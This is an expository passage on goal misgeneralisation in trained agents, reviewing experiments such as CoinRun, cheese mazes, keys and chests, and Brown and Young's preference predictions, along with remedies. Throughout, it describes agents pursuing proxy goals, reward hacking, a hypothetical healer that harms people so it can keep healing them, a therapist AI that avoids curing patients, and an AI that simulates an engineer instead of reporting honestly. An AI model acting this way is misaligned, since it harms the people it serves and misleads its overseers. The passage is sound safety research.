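Langosco and colleagues' formal test, described earlier, compares how well a goal and a fixed rule explain an agent's path. They tried it only on grid-world paths they had written themselves to resemble the behaviour of trained agents. The calculation would be far too large for the CoinRun agent, and the result would also depend on which fixed rules the test included. In the grid, a rule could respond only to what lay directly ahead. In CoinRun, "go right, and jump if something is in the way" is also a fixed rule, and it might predict the agent's behaviour about as well as the goal of reaching the far end.

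In training, the coin was always next to the wall at the end of the level, so the experimenters tested whether the agent was heading for the wall by making the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times, and each time walked through it and kept going right. The critic, however, predicted the highest return just before the wall and lower returns once the agent had passed through. The actor had learned to move right, while the critic had learned from the same reward to value being at the wall.

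This rules out the wall as the actor's target but does not show whether the actor has a goal or a habit. An agent with the goal of getting as far right as possible and one with a habit of moving right would both walk through the wall. A better test would be a level where the agent must first go left to reach the right-hand end. An agent with the goal should take the detour, if it can plan one, while an agent with the habit should get stuck. Both published definitions of goal misgeneralisation can cover a habit if the behaviour is competent enough. Showing that the agent has an internally represented goal, in Ngo and colleagues' stricter sense, would require evidence of prediction, which these experiments do not provide.

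Alternatively, the agent may never have distinguished the coin from the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's predictions for 950 images at different stages of a level, with and without a coin in view, and found that the coin made no discernible difference.

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found more direct evidence. They trained controllers to decide, at each step, whether the CoinRun agent should act for itself or hand over to an expert. The training levels had misplaced coins, so it would have helped the controllers to learn when the coin mattered. A controller that received the game's image called the expert 11.4% of the time when a coin was present and never when it was absent. Another controller received only the agent's internal summary of the image, taken from the next-to-last layer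 of its network. It called for help less often when a coin was present, 6.1% of the time against 13.4%, and tended to call near ledges instead. If that summary had contained the coin's position, the controller could have learned to use it.

Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal state does not seem to represent the coin at all. That may be slightly too strong, since an earlier layer could represent the coin and a later one discard it. Langosco and colleagues also found that their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent would if the coin were invisible, so the coin may have influenced the agent slightly.

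If the agent could not perceive the coin, whether its failure was one of capability depends, by Shah and colleagues' definition, on how much further training it would need. Armstrong and colleagues taught an agent to go back for misplaced coins with 100,000 extra steps, which is 0.05% of the 200 million steps in the original training. This suggests that the ability was easy to learn, although their method is proprietary and they do not fully describe it.

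The results were different in the cheese maze. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, examined one of the original maze networks, trained with the cheese anywhere in a five-by-five region at the top right. They tested it in about 5,000 mazes where the paths to the cheese and to the corner diverged. The mouse reached the cheese in about 71% of them, so the network had not learned to ignore cheese. A simple statistical model using three distances in the maze correctly predicted whether the mouse would reach the cheese 82.4% of the time. The mouse was more likely to go for cheese that was closer in a straight line, even when the number of steps to it was the same.

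Mini and colleagues found eleven channels in the network, each a grid of numbers, that tracked the cheese's position. When they replaced these numbers with ones recorded in another maze, the network's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of cases if the cheese was in a different place in that maze, compared with 11% if it was in the same place. Raising one of the 32,768 numbers at that stage of the network often made the mouse ignore the real cheese and head towards the corresponding spot in the maze.

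This mouse therefore noticed the cheese and sometimes pursued it, but in other mazes it went for the corner. Training may explain the contrast with CoinRun. The cheese moved around within a region, so the mouse benefited from locating it rather than just heading for the region. The CoinRun agent could ignore the coin, which always stood at the end of the level, because running right would reach it anyway.

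A healer might likewise have learned only enough about people's health to find the next wound, or it might care about health in some situations and about performing treatments in others. These two problems would need different fixes.

### Remedies that start from a suspected difference

The simplest remedy is to vary whatever might mislead the agent, as Langosco and colleagues did with the coin's position, but someone has to suspect beforehand that the position matters. Their original 100,000 levels already varied in most other respects, and the agent still learned the wrong goal.

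Other environments can need more or less than the 2% that worked in CoinRun. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, built new mazes in which they could control how often the cheese was away from its usual place. With ordinary random sampling of levels, the mouse kept going to the corner until the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of training mazes. When the cheese was usually on a dish, placing it elsewhere in 1% of mazes was enough to stop the mouse from going to the dish instead.

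They also proved that rare exceptions can fail to help. Suppose a perfect run scores 1 and training stops when the average score is within ε of the best possible. If the two goals require different behaviour in a fraction α of levels, an agent that follows the proxy loses at most α on average, so training can end with that agent whenever α is no larger than ε. For example, if the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of mazes and training gets within 2% of the best score, training can end with a mouse that always goes to the corner. The theorem shows only that this can happen, since what an agent learns also depends on what is easy for its network to learn.

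A policy that people can read may reveal the problem before any test does. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) trains a decision tree, instead of a neural network, to choose actions. In one small grid world, the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved. The tree solved the task, but reading it showed that the agent had learned only to follow the wall and avoid lava, not to find the goal. When the researchers moved the goal and the lava, the agent got stuck, as they had expected. After retraining with both in random positions, the agent identified the goal and walked to it.

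Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found a similar surprise in the table-tennis video game Pong. Their agents chose actions using a decision tree whose inputs were named quantities, such as the distance between two objects. The tree showed that an agent was lining up its paddle with the opponent's instead of with the ball. The game's built-in opponent follows the ball, so the opponent's height and the ball's were more than 99% correlated. When the researchers hid the opponent, scores fell to the level of random play, both for this agent and for ordinary neural networks. Removing the opponent from the tree's inputs and retraining fixed the problem.

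A common method of explaining neural networks had not revealed this. Its maps of the parts of the image that influenced the ordinary agents highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looked sensible.

In both examples the agent also lost its competence, either getting stuck or playing at random because the thing it was following had vanished, so neither is a clean case of goal misgeneralisation. But the trees exposed a wrong target without anyone guessing it before training. Someone still had to recognise it as wrong and choose what to randomise or remove. The trees in the grid-world study averaged about 50 nodes, and this would be much harder with a tree of thousands of branches. Delfosse and colleagues also relied on a nearly perfect list of the objects on screen, which a robot in a real ward would not have.

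In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) paused a cheese-seeking mouse two-thirds of the way through training and showed examples of its behaviour to GPT-4 Turbo. In 80% of queries, the model pointed out that the examples did not distinguish the cheese from its location. They then ran the mouse in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, asked the model which of two runs it preferred, and trained a new reward function on its answers. The mouse finished training in the original mazes with this new reward.

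The method improved results for seven of the ten sizes of cheese region tested. It made no difference when the cheese was always in the corner, because a mouse that went to the corner always found it, leaving no mistakes for the new reward to correct. GPT-4 Turbo correctly judged whether a path reached the cheese 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, but it could solve only 10% of the mazes itself.

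It is less clear how well this method identifies problems in advance. In the published example, the model listed eight possible problems, including moving walls, irregular mazes and false cheeses. Nait El Barj and Sautory acted on the one about location, which they already knew was the real problem. Without that knowledge, they would have had to try the others as well.

### Keeping more than one reward in mind

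Armstrong and colleagues instead built an agent that does not settle on a single interpretation of its reward. The agent first trained on ordinary CoinRun levels, then explored 50 levels with misplaced coins, without reward. Their algorithm looked for reward functions that agreed in training but disagreed on the new images. It produced two, which corresponded to getting the coin and reaching the right-hand end.

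A "prudent" agent that pursued the average of the two candidate rewards got the coin in 65.42% of test levels, up from 59.13% for the standard agent. The researchers also showed a person one typical image for each reward and asked which reward was right. After this single answer and the brief extra training, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. The paper gives no score for an agent trained on misplaced coins with the true reward, so it is hard to know how much more the agent could have improved.

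The algorithm needed unlabelled examples of levels where the coin had moved, but nobody had to specify in advance that it would move. Similarly, the healer would have to observe the new ward before it was allowed to act, and then ask someone whether they wanted treatments or healthy people. The method works only if the right answer is among the candidates.

### Searching for the levels where the agent does worst

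As a remedy, Abdel Sadek and colleagues choose training levels by regret, which is the best possible score in a level minus the agent's score. A mouse that always goes to the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and high regret when it is elsewhere. An adversary that keeps selecting the levels with the highest regret will therefore find those with the cheese outside the corner, without being programmed to look for them. The mouse trains on these levels until it stops ignoring the cheese. The method is called minimax regret because the agent minimises the maximum regret that the adversary can find.

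The guarantee follows almost directly from the definition of regret. In the basic setting, the agent can see everything about the level, so a perfect policy would have zero regret on every level. An agent whose worst regret is at most ε therefore scores within ε of the best possible on every level, and so on any mixture of levels it might meet later.

Real training only approximates this. One method stores high-regret levels and replays them, and a more advanced one also edits stored levels to make similar ones. In the corner maze, all the regret-based methods worked when 1% of the underlying levels had misplaced cheese, while ordinary sampling needed 10%. The best combination worked at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000. But it used a program that calculated the best possible score for each maze exactly, which designers can't normally do.

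Without that program, the method has to estimate the best score from the agent's past successes. If the agent has never done well in a level, the level looks impossible even if a better agent could solve it, and the adversary may not choose it. This is why the more advanced method did worse than ordinary sampling in a harder task with keys and chests.

Designers can use minimax regret without knowing the proxy in advance, but their simulator must be able to produce levels that expose it, and the reward in those levels must be correct. When no training level had misplaced cheese, replaying levels could not help, but edits that could move the cheese still helped. Similarly, the adversary could correct a healer that pursued treatment for its own sake only if the simulator included wards with nobody to treat and deducted points for wounds. The researchers acknowledge that rewards may be least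 reliable in such rare situations.

### Asking a mentor

An agent could also ask for help when it meets something unfamiliar. Trinh and colleagues let the CoinRun agent hand over to a mentor, another agent trained on levels with misplaced coins. They first had it ask whenever it was unsure which action to take. This improved its results, but it seldom asked at the coin. It mostly asked at the right-hand wall, after it had run past the coin.

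They then used a separate program to look for unusual images, or unusual patterns in the agent's internal summary of them. Both methods worked better than relying on the agent's uncertainty, but neither beat asking for help at random moments. Random requests probably did well because many came early enough for the mentor to guide the agent to the coin. The controllers that had practised on misplaced coins timed their requests much better, but an agent meeting a new situation has had no such practice.

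Random requests can work even if nobody foresees the difference, but they require a mentor who knows what to do in the new situation and has time to answer. Requests based on uncertainty might suit the healer better than they suited the CoinRun agent, because a ward with nobody to treat could leave the healer unsure before it had hurt anyone. But a healer that had already worked out that it could create patients by hurting people would have no reason to be unsure.

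## Keys, shields and trees pursued after they stopped being useful

The CoinRun agent ran towards a place where the coin happened to be. Healing is more closely connected to health than that place was to the coin, because healing is a means to health. Agents can also learn to pursue a means for its own sake, and in several published experiments they kept pursuing one after it had stopped being useful.

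### Keys that open nothing

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes containing keys and locked chests, an idea they credit to Matthew Barnett. The agent picked up keys by walking over them, used up one key per chest, and earned reward only for opening chests. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was worth having, but the test mazes had the opposite ratio.

In the test mazes, the agent routinely went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Occasionally it left chests unopened and spent the rest of the episode trying to reach keys it already had, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen. Its average return was much lower than in training, but Langosco and colleagues give no figure for how often it collected keys it could not use.

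Langosco and colleagues describe the agent's goal as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. The agent can't have learned to want only keys, since collecting keys alone would have earned no reward in training. The goal they describe was good enough in training because chests were plentiful, so the agent could concentrate on finding keys.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues rebuilt the task with three keys and ten chests in most training mazes, and ten keys and three chests in the test mazes. With ordinary random sampling, the agent kept putting keys first until about 10% of the training mazes had more keys than chests, whereas in CoinRun, misplacing the coin in 2% of levels had been enough to change the agent's behaviour. This may be partly because collecting a useless key reduces the agent's reward so little. With Langosco and colleagues' discount factor of 0.999, a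 twenty-step detour lowers the value of the remaining chests by only about 2%, if the agent still has time to open them.

### Shields against monsters that are gone

The experimenters changed the mazes in the keys task, but in two experiments by Shah and colleagues, the agent changed its own situation by doing its job well.

The first took place on a 14-by-14 grid that started with five monsters, five shields and five apples. The agent gains 1 point for each apple it collects and nothing for picking up a shield. It loses 1 point when a monster catches it, unless it is carrying a shield, in which case the monster and the shield both disappear. The best plan is to collect mainly shields while monsters remain and mainly apples once they are gone.

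Shields matter a great deal at first because the monsters chase the agent and sometimes move twice in a turn, so it can't outrun them for long. In one recorded run, an agent without a shield lost four points in three steps.

Shah and colleagues trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps, with ten agents for each length. They set aside the best and worst of each ten and tested the other eight on 100 episodes of 200 steps. Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, but later a trained agent has often destroyed them all. The agents trained on 25-step episodes had seldom experienced this. In the test, they kept gathering shields and collected fewer apples than the agents trained on 200-step episodes.

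The agents trained on 100 steps behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200. Once the monsters had gone, they picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random.

The agents with the shortest training still had some interest in apples. Shah and colleagues place these agents' goal somewhere between "always prefer shields" and "prefer shields when there are monsters". Training had also given the agents the information to tell the two apart, since they had earned reward for eating apples but never for picking up a shield.

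Another explanation is that these agents behaved as if more monsters might come. They could see the whole grid, so they were not overlooking any, but they had had little chance to learn that destroyed monsters stay destroyed. That would be a mistaken belief rather than a mistaken goal, and Shah and colleagues' definition does not separate the two. A healer that bandaged healthy people because it expected them to get hurt might stop once it learned that they were safe, but one that simply wanted to bandage people would continue.

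### The woodcutter that ran out of trees

The second experiment had no separate test. An agent on a 10-by-10 grid with ten trees earned 1 for each tree it chopped down, and it went on acting and learning without the grid ever being reset. When n trees are left, and n is less than ten, the chance of a new one appearing at each step is

max(0.000001, 0.3 × log(1 + n) / log 11)

The table shows what this means for the agent.

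| Trees left | Chance of a new tree per step | Average wait (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 28.8% | 3.5 |
| 6 | 24.3% | 4.1 |
| 3 | 17.3% | 5.8 |
| 1 | 8.7% | 11.5 |
| 0 | 0.0001% | 1,000,000 |

Cutting down the last tree therefore earns 1 and then leaves the agent waiting, on average, for a million steps.

At first the agent moved at random and seldom chopped anything, so there were usually ten trees. For a while, its reward rose as it got better at chopping. Then it cut down all the trees in most of the 256 training copies of the grid, and its reward stayed close to zero for a long time. Eventually it learned to leave the last few trees alone, and the trees recovered. By the end it rarely chopped when there were fewer than seven trees, and most grids had between six and nine. When Shah and colleagues set the minimum chance of regrowth to zero, the agent still destroyed all the trees, and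 they never grew back.

This is less clearly a case of a means becoming an end, because chopping earned the reward all along and it was chopping faster that stopped being useful. The agent may also have lacked knowledge rather than had the wrong goal, since it had seldom chopped fast enough to learn that trees could run out. Shah and colleagues count it as goal misgeneralisation because the agent could already chop at a chosen speed, which is the skill that sustainable chopping requires.

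The healer could cause the same kind of change itself. If it became good enough to treat everyone, it would empty its ward and face a situation it had never met in training, even though no one had moved it.

The woodcutter eventually learned to leave some trees standing so that there would always be more to chop, as its designers wanted. This recovery is not reassuring, because a healer that earned a point per treatment and learned the same restraint would leave some patients ill so that it could keep treating them.

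### A question with nothing to ask

The language model that generated the question "What's 6?" before adding 6 and 2 was Gopher, which has 280 billion parameters. Shah and colleagues used no reinforcement learning and did not adjust the model's weights. They gave it only ten examples in its prompt, each with exactly two unknowns, as in j + o − 6.

Shah and colleagues then tried expressions with between zero and three unknowns, using 100 randomly generated prompts for each number. The model generalised correctly to one and three unknowns, so it had learned more than to ask two questions. When there were no unknowns, it tended to ask a needless question before answering. In one case it asked for the value of 6, and correctly answered 8 after the user told it. The researchers describe its goal as asking at least one question before giving an answer.

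The prompt began by explaining that an expression might have "zero or more unknown variables" and that the computer gives the answer once it has all the values. The model had this description but followed the pattern in the examples. Gopher dates from 2021, and a current model might follow the description.

### Why a means becomes an end

The keys task shows most clearly how this happens, because we can write down what a key is really worth. Ignoring delays, the most that an agent can earn in a maze with K keys and C chests is

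min(K, C)

which is the smaller of the two numbers. Another key adds 1 if there are fewer keys than chests, and nothing otherwise. In the original training mazes there were always fewer keys, so min(K, C) was simply K. A network that had learned "every key is worth 1" would have predicted its return just as well as one that compared keys with chests. In a maze with ten keys and three chests, the simpler rule gives 10 when the right answer is 3.

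The simpler rule is probably also easier to learn, since the network does not have to count the chests.

The agent also reaches a key before it reaches the chest. The learning algorithm can strengthen an action as soon as the predicted return rises, without waiting for the reward. If the nearest chest is ten steps beyond a key and the discount factor is 0.999, the chest's reward is worth about 99% of its full value when the agent picks up the key. Once the network has learned that keys lead to chests, an unexpected key can strengthen the agent's behaviour almost as much as opening a chest would. Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent may have learned to pursue keys because it comes across them more often than it opens chests.

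If training never includes surplus keys, an agent loses nothing by valuing every key. Rare exceptions reduce its score only slightly, as with the misplaced coins. If 1% of mazes have surplus keys and the agent loses a tenth of a point in each, it loses a thousandth of a point per maze on average, which gives it little incentive to learn when a key is useful. Training is more likely to correct the agent if the exceptions are more common or reduce its score more, as happened with longer episodes for the agents that collected shields.

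Valuing a means directly can also help an agent. Langosco and colleagues cite a 2010 finding by Singh and others that agents with limited experience or computing power often earn more of the true reward when trained on a proxy. An agent that had to work out why each key mattered might never open a chest. Designers who try to prevent every shortcut of this kind could therefore end up with an agent that learns very little.

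An agent is less likely to pursue a useless version of something if it regularly goes on to use the real thing. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent in the game Minecraft, where players need a crafting table to make a pickaxe. The agent earned reward for obtaining the table, and it found a glitch that put an unusable one in its inventory. This was a flawed reward rather than goal misgeneralisation. The problem did not occur when the researchers started from a model trained on the first few minutes of human play, in which people make real tables and tools. An agent that often reaches later rewards loses more than it gains by taking the fake table.

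### When the reward changes as well

In the keys and monster tasks, the situation changed but the reward stayed the same. Brown and Young changed the reward and found that earlier goals persisted. They trained agents for 3 million steps to reach one kind of object in a maze, such as a red cross, then for another 3 million to reach a different kind. They then offered the agents 276 pairings of objects and recorded which object each agent went to first.

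The agents still favoured the colour or shape of their first goal, even when the second goal had neither. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents came to value it more strongly and learned to value the second goal's other feature much less than they otherwise would have. The order of training could therefore change which objects an agent ended up preferring.

These objects were themselves goals in the first stage, so the experiment shows only that a learned preference can persist, not that a means can become an end. But it suggests that if someone first trains a healer to perform treatments and later rewards it for people's health, some of the earlier drive to treat people might remain, especially if treating them still earns reward.

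### How small a value can do harm

Marklund and colleagues show, in an example with three states, that even a slight attachment to a means can lead to the worst possible result.

Suppose an agent starts in an ordinary state that earns nothing and has a 1% chance at each step of moving to the means. It loses 1 for each step it spends there. From the means it can stay or go straight to the end, which earns 100 and returns it to the ordinary state. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step, while staying at the means loses 1 per step.

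Now suppose the agent values each step at the means at +1 instead of −1, only a hundredth of the value it places on the end. By its own measure, the full cycle now earns 101 in 102 steps, or about 0.99 per step, while staying at the means earns 1 per step. So it stays, and its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest possible. It does better by its own measure this way because it can remain at the means as long as it likes but can reach the end only rarely.

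Marklund and colleagues' result concerns flawed reward functions, but an agent could learn the same values under a correct reward. If it could stay at the means during training, it would lose a point at every step and would probably learn to leave. The mistake is more likely to survive if staying becomes possible only after training.

In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to use a ladder to get a key and complete the level. One agent's reward function, learned from people's judgements, gave reward for reaching the top of the ladder because that was a step towards the key. Completing the level would have ended the game, so the agent stayed on the top rung.

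Their hypothetical example is closer to the healer. An AI therapist is meant to treat people with obsessive compulsive disorder by asking them to resist a compulsion, such as washing their hands, for a minute at first and then for longer. Its reward function, learned from choices between therapy transcripts, rewards each short success. A cured patient stops coming and brings in no more reward. The therapist does not make anyone ill, but to keep earning reward it asks for only one minute each time and never builds up to the longer periods that would cure the patient.

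### The taste for sugar

Langosco and colleagues compare these learned goals with the drives that evolution gave people. The taste for sugar is much like the desire for keys. For most of human history, sweet food was scarce and a good source of energy, so people who liked it did well without knowing why. Now sugar is cheap and plentiful, and people still like it even when it harms them. The taste persists even when people know what it was for, and some satisfy it with artificial sweeteners that provide almost no energy.

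One objection is that evolution and reinforcement learning work too differently for us to learn much from comparing them. Evolution selects genes, which influence behaviour only by building a brain that then does its own learning. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy itself, often after a few minutes of play. Designers who notice an agent hoarding keys can also add mazes with too many keys to its training, whereas the taste for sugar could not be corrected in this way before sugar became cheap.

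This seems a good reason not to use human appetites to estimate how often trained agents will go wrong. But the comparison still shows that a drive can outlast its purpose in a learner far more capable than a maze agent.

People also sometimes create a need so that they can enjoy satisfying it, such as by taking a long walk to work up an appetite before a big dinner. This takes some foresight, and it is usually harmless, partly because hunger goes away after a meal.

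### From keeping a drive to creating a need

Trained agents have created or prolonged a need when a flawed reward gave them a reason to. The Pokémon agents sought out bats that would drain their health, and the StarCraft agents let their enemies' shields recover. Both were earning the reward they were trained on, so these cases don't show whether an agent would do the same after training on a correct reward.

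In the experiments with keys, shields, trees and arithmetic, drives or habits outlast their purpose, but no agent creates the need it then serves. The experiments were not designed to test whether an agent would do this. The agents could not make more chests or release more monsters, and Gopher did not choose the sums.

The agents that collected keys and shields would have had no reason to create chests or monsters, because an agent can pick up a key when there are no chests and a shield when there are no monsters. A healer, however, can't heal someone who is well. If it has a drive to heal and no one to heal, it has to find an injured person, injure someone or go without.

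A closer test would use a drive that, like healing, depends on a need. Suppose an agent loses 1 point of reward per step for every monster on the grid and learns to destroy monsters. Pressing a button releases another monster and lowers the agent's reward. In training, as in the crowded ward, there are always more monsters than the agent has time to destroy, so even an agent that wanted to destroy as many as possible would have no use for the button. The experimenters then put the agent on an empty grid with the same button. If it repeatedly released monsters and destroyed them, it would be doing what the healer does. If it did nothing, it might have learned the right goal, or it might be unable to predict what the button does.

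Even a positive result would show only that this can happen. Shah and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own work, since they designed many of their examples to produce goal misgeneralisation. To find out how likely it is, they suggest that after training, researchers vary features that stayed the same during training and measure what fraction lead to the wrong goal.

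## Why a learned goal is hard to predict

Varying whatever stayed the same in training, as Shah and colleagues suggest, reveals an agent's goal only after the agent has learned it. Designers would rather know earlier, from the reward and the training itself. The main argument that they can't runs in four steps:

1. Several different goals would earn an agent the same reward in training.
2. In some situations outside training, those goals require different actions.
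3. The agent's performance in training therefore doesn't show which goal it has.
4. Designers can't add every situation in which the goals differ, because they can't list them all.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who believe that superhuman AI would almost certainly kill everyone, give an example on a web page accompanying their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An AI trained to paint a barn red might come to want smooth arm movements, approving looks from the owner or bright colours, and most likely some mixture. Any of these would get the barn painted. But if the owner went away, an AI that wanted approving looks would have no reason to keep painting, and one that wanted bright colours might switch to orange.

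More training of the same kind doesn't show which goal an agent has learned. *IABIED Book Review* (2026), an assessment of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, lists four goals that fit the original CoinRun levels: reaching the coin, the end of the level, something yellow or something round. An agent with any of these goals would have earned the same reward in a million such levels, so only a level in which the goals conflict can show which one it learned.

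Designers can add training environments that vary a feature once they think of that feature. Suppose a healer's training wards are all alike in thirty yes-or-no features, such as whether patients can leave and whether the medicine cupboard is locked. Changing one feature at a time takes thirty tests, and trying every combination takes over a billion. Neither approach would reveal the effect of a feature the designers hadn't listed.

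Designers can examine an agent's internal workings as well as its performance, and the argument is weakest where it assumes they have only performance to go on. Researchers found where the maze-solving mouse's network represents the cheese, and a readable decision tree showed that the Pong agent had learned the wrong target. But those agents were small, and the researchers already knew which objects might matter.

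### A formal version

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) formalise the argument in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They write U for the objective used in training and Ũ for some other one. Training is ambiguous between the two if exactly the same policies are optimal for both in every distribution of situations it includes. Ũ substantially diverges from U if, in some distribution, every policy that is optimal for Ũ scores far below the best possible on U. An agent's goal misgeneralises if the agent is optimal for U in training but, in new situations, is optimal for Ũ and does very badly on U.

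The crowded ward meets these conditions. Let U be people's health and Ũ the amount of healing. In this ward, the optimal policies for both goals are those that heal an injured person at every step. In the ward where everyone is well, the optimal policies for Ũ alternate between striking and healing people, which scores far worse on health than waiting.

Friedl and colleagues then prove that a training method may produce an agent whose goal misgeneralises if training is ambiguous between U and a substantially divergent Ũ, and the method may produce any agent that is optimal in training. The proof follows almost directly from the definitions. An agent that pursues health in the training wards and healing everywhere else is optimal in training, so the method may produce it.

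A better understanding of the world would not remove the ambiguity about an agent's goal. Friedl and colleagues cite a theorem by Richens and Everitt showing that an agent able to adapt optimally to every change in its environment must have learned what causes what in it. But the theorem takes the agent's goal as given. A healer could know exactly how strikes cause injuries, and its goal could still be either to keep people healthy or to keep healing them.

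The paper is mainly about honesty. Suppose developers train an AI to judge whether pieces of code are correct, using a human engineer's verdicts, and the engineer makes no mistakes on the training examples. An AI that reports whether the code is correct and one that reports what the engineer would conclude both score perfectly in training. They differ on code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice. So even perfect feedback may produce an AI that simulates the engineer instead of reporting what it believes. If the engineer does make mistakes in training, and the AI can learn the pattern in them, then every optimal agent simulates the engineer.

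Whether the case with perfect feedback is goal misgeneralisation depends on what counts as the reward. If the reward is the engineer's verdict, the simulator would still score full marks on the subtle code, so judged by its score this is misspecification. If the reward is correctness, and the engineer's verdict is only a way of measuring it, the simulator would lose marks and its goal has misgeneralised.

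The theorem depends heavily on the condition that training may produce any agent that is optimal in training. Friedl and colleagues describe such a method as "indifferent" between capable agents. The theorem does not give the probability that the wrong agent will result, and it would not apply to a method that always favoured health over healing. To predict a goal, designers need to know which goal real training favours when several fit.

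### Which goals maze agents learned

Brown and Young studied this with the maze agents that kept some of their old preferences after the reward changed. Each agent saw an 8-by-8 maze as a picture. It earned 1 for reaching the goal object and lost 0.1 for every other step. The goal was a cross, plus, diamond or ring in red, blue or black, which made twelve possible objects. An agent trained to reach red crosses in otherwise empty mazes could succeed by looking for red things, crosses or only red crosses.

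Brown and Young trained one agent on each of the twelve objects, then trained eight copies of each agent, each on a different second goal. This gave 108 agents for the first analysis. They trained another 190 agents with distractors, extra objects that gave no reward, bringing the total to 298. For the tests, they added the colour green and two new shapes, making 24 objects and 24 × 23 / 2 = 276 pairs. They tested every agent on each pair 100 times.

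The agents might have chosen erratically, since training had never rewarded them for ranking unfamiliar objects. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that

P(A before B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

where a and b are the two scores. If A scores 1 more than B, and B scores 1 more than C, the agent should choose A over B 73% of the time, B over C 73% and A over C 88%. An agent that preferred A to B, B to C and C to A could not fit any set of scores. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and predicted the rest. Leaving out near-ties, they correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in 89.73% of the held-out pairs.

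Shape usually counted for more than colour, but not always. The agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red things. The agent trained on red diamonds strongly preferred red things and only weakly preferred diamonds. Someone who had tested only the first agent would have expected the second to follow shape as well. Crosses had the strongest influence of any feature. Black had the weakest, perhaps because the maze walls were also black.

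### Predicting preferences from training

Brown and Young then tried to predict an agent's preferences from its training history alone. Their method, "latent policy gradients", replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with ten hidden numbers, from which it calculates a value for each colour and shape. An object's value v is the value of its colour plus that of its shape. When an agent meets objects A and B, the predicted probability that it reaches A first is

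e^(v_A) / (e^(v_A) + e^(v_B) + 1)

where the 1 allows for the agent reaching neither in time.

The method simulates training by changing the hidden numbers in whatever direction makes the agent more likely to reach its goal. It stops when the goal's value reaches a target, which is about 1.43 with the fitted numbers. If training on goal g runs until then, the value of any feature f changes by

(1.43 − v_g) × K(f, g) / K(g, g)

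K measures how strongly training on one thing affects the value of another. Brown and Young estimated it from the agents' choices. Crosses have a high K with themselves, so they gain value quickly, while black gains value slowly.

The figures in the table come from this formula with Brown and Young's fitted numbers. To simplify their method, every value starts at zero and each stage runs to the target.

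| Training | Value of red | Value of crosses | Value of diamonds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.47 | 0.97 | −0.05 |
| Red diamond | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.63 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.03 | 0.82 | 0.40 |

After training on red diamonds, red is already valuable, so a red cross starts the second stage partway to the target. That leaves less to learn about crosses, which end up worth 0.36 instead of 0.97. By this calculation, the agent would still choose a diamond over a cross of the same colour, even though the second half of its training rewarded only red crosses.

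The real agents followed a similar pattern. When Brown and Young trained the red-diamond agent on red crosses, its preference for red grew, but its preference for crosses stayed much weaker than that of an agent trained only on red crosses. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals "blocking". An animal that has learned that a light predicts food learns little about a sound that later accompanies the light.

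The next table gives the average error when Brown and Young used their method to predict the results of training it had not been fitted to. For the first column, they held out a quarter of the training histories at a time. For the second, they fitted the method to agents with one stage of training and predicted agents with two. For the third, they fitted it to agents trained without distractors and predicted agents trained with them.

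| Method | Held-out histories | Two stages | Distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent policy gradients | 0.153 | 0.185 | 0.154 |
| Ignoring the order of stages | 0.155 | 0.202 | 0.158 |
| Using only the last stage | 0.207 | 0.264 | 0.190 |
| Assuming equal chances | 0.368 | 0.378 | 0.366 |

For two-stage training, the method had roughly half the error of assuming equal chances, and it reduced the error slightly more in the other tests. Ignoring all stages before the last made the predictions much worse, but ignoring the order of the stages made them only slightly worse, so the order effects are real but account for little of the variation. In 87.71% of pairs, the method correctly picked the object that an agent reached more often when it was fitted to all the data. This fell to 79.03% after excluding runs in which the agent reached neither object.

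This is good evidence that training selects systematically among goals that fit the reward. But Brown and Young could not have worked out the preferences from the reward alone. They had to watch agents choose between objects outside training to estimate 57 numbers, and they specified which colours and shapes to include.

### What another run might have produced

Brown and Young trained only one agent for each training history, so their results don't show how much an agent's preferences would change if they repeated its training. Ramanauskas and Şimşek repeated their training hundreds of times and found that chance could change which goal an agent learned.

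The original agents may have preferred a yellow gem to a red line simply because they often couldn't see the line. They saw a shrunken image of the maze, and the shrinking made lines invisible about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. Ramanauskas and Şimşek first had to rule this out, so they redrew the objects to keep both visible and used small mazes without dead ends. Their first agent still preferred the gem.

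They then trained another 100 agents to reach a yellow line on plain black backgrounds, changing only the random seed, and offered them a red line and a green one. Roughly as many agents preferred red as preferred green, and many had no strong preference. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, which suggests it had learned something about shape as well.

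These differences would not have shown up in the training scores. A trained agent typically reached an object in about 4 steps, compared with 96 for an agent moving at random, and agents that preferred different objects could be equally quick.

Brown and Young's colours may have made their agents more predictable. Red, blue and green each appeared in only one of the image's three colour grids, so an agent had only one grid from which it could learn to find each colour. It could have learned to find yellow from either the red grid or the green one. Some of the prediction errors may still come from chance differences between runs, and training several agents on each history would show how many.

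### Does it help to count the possible goals?

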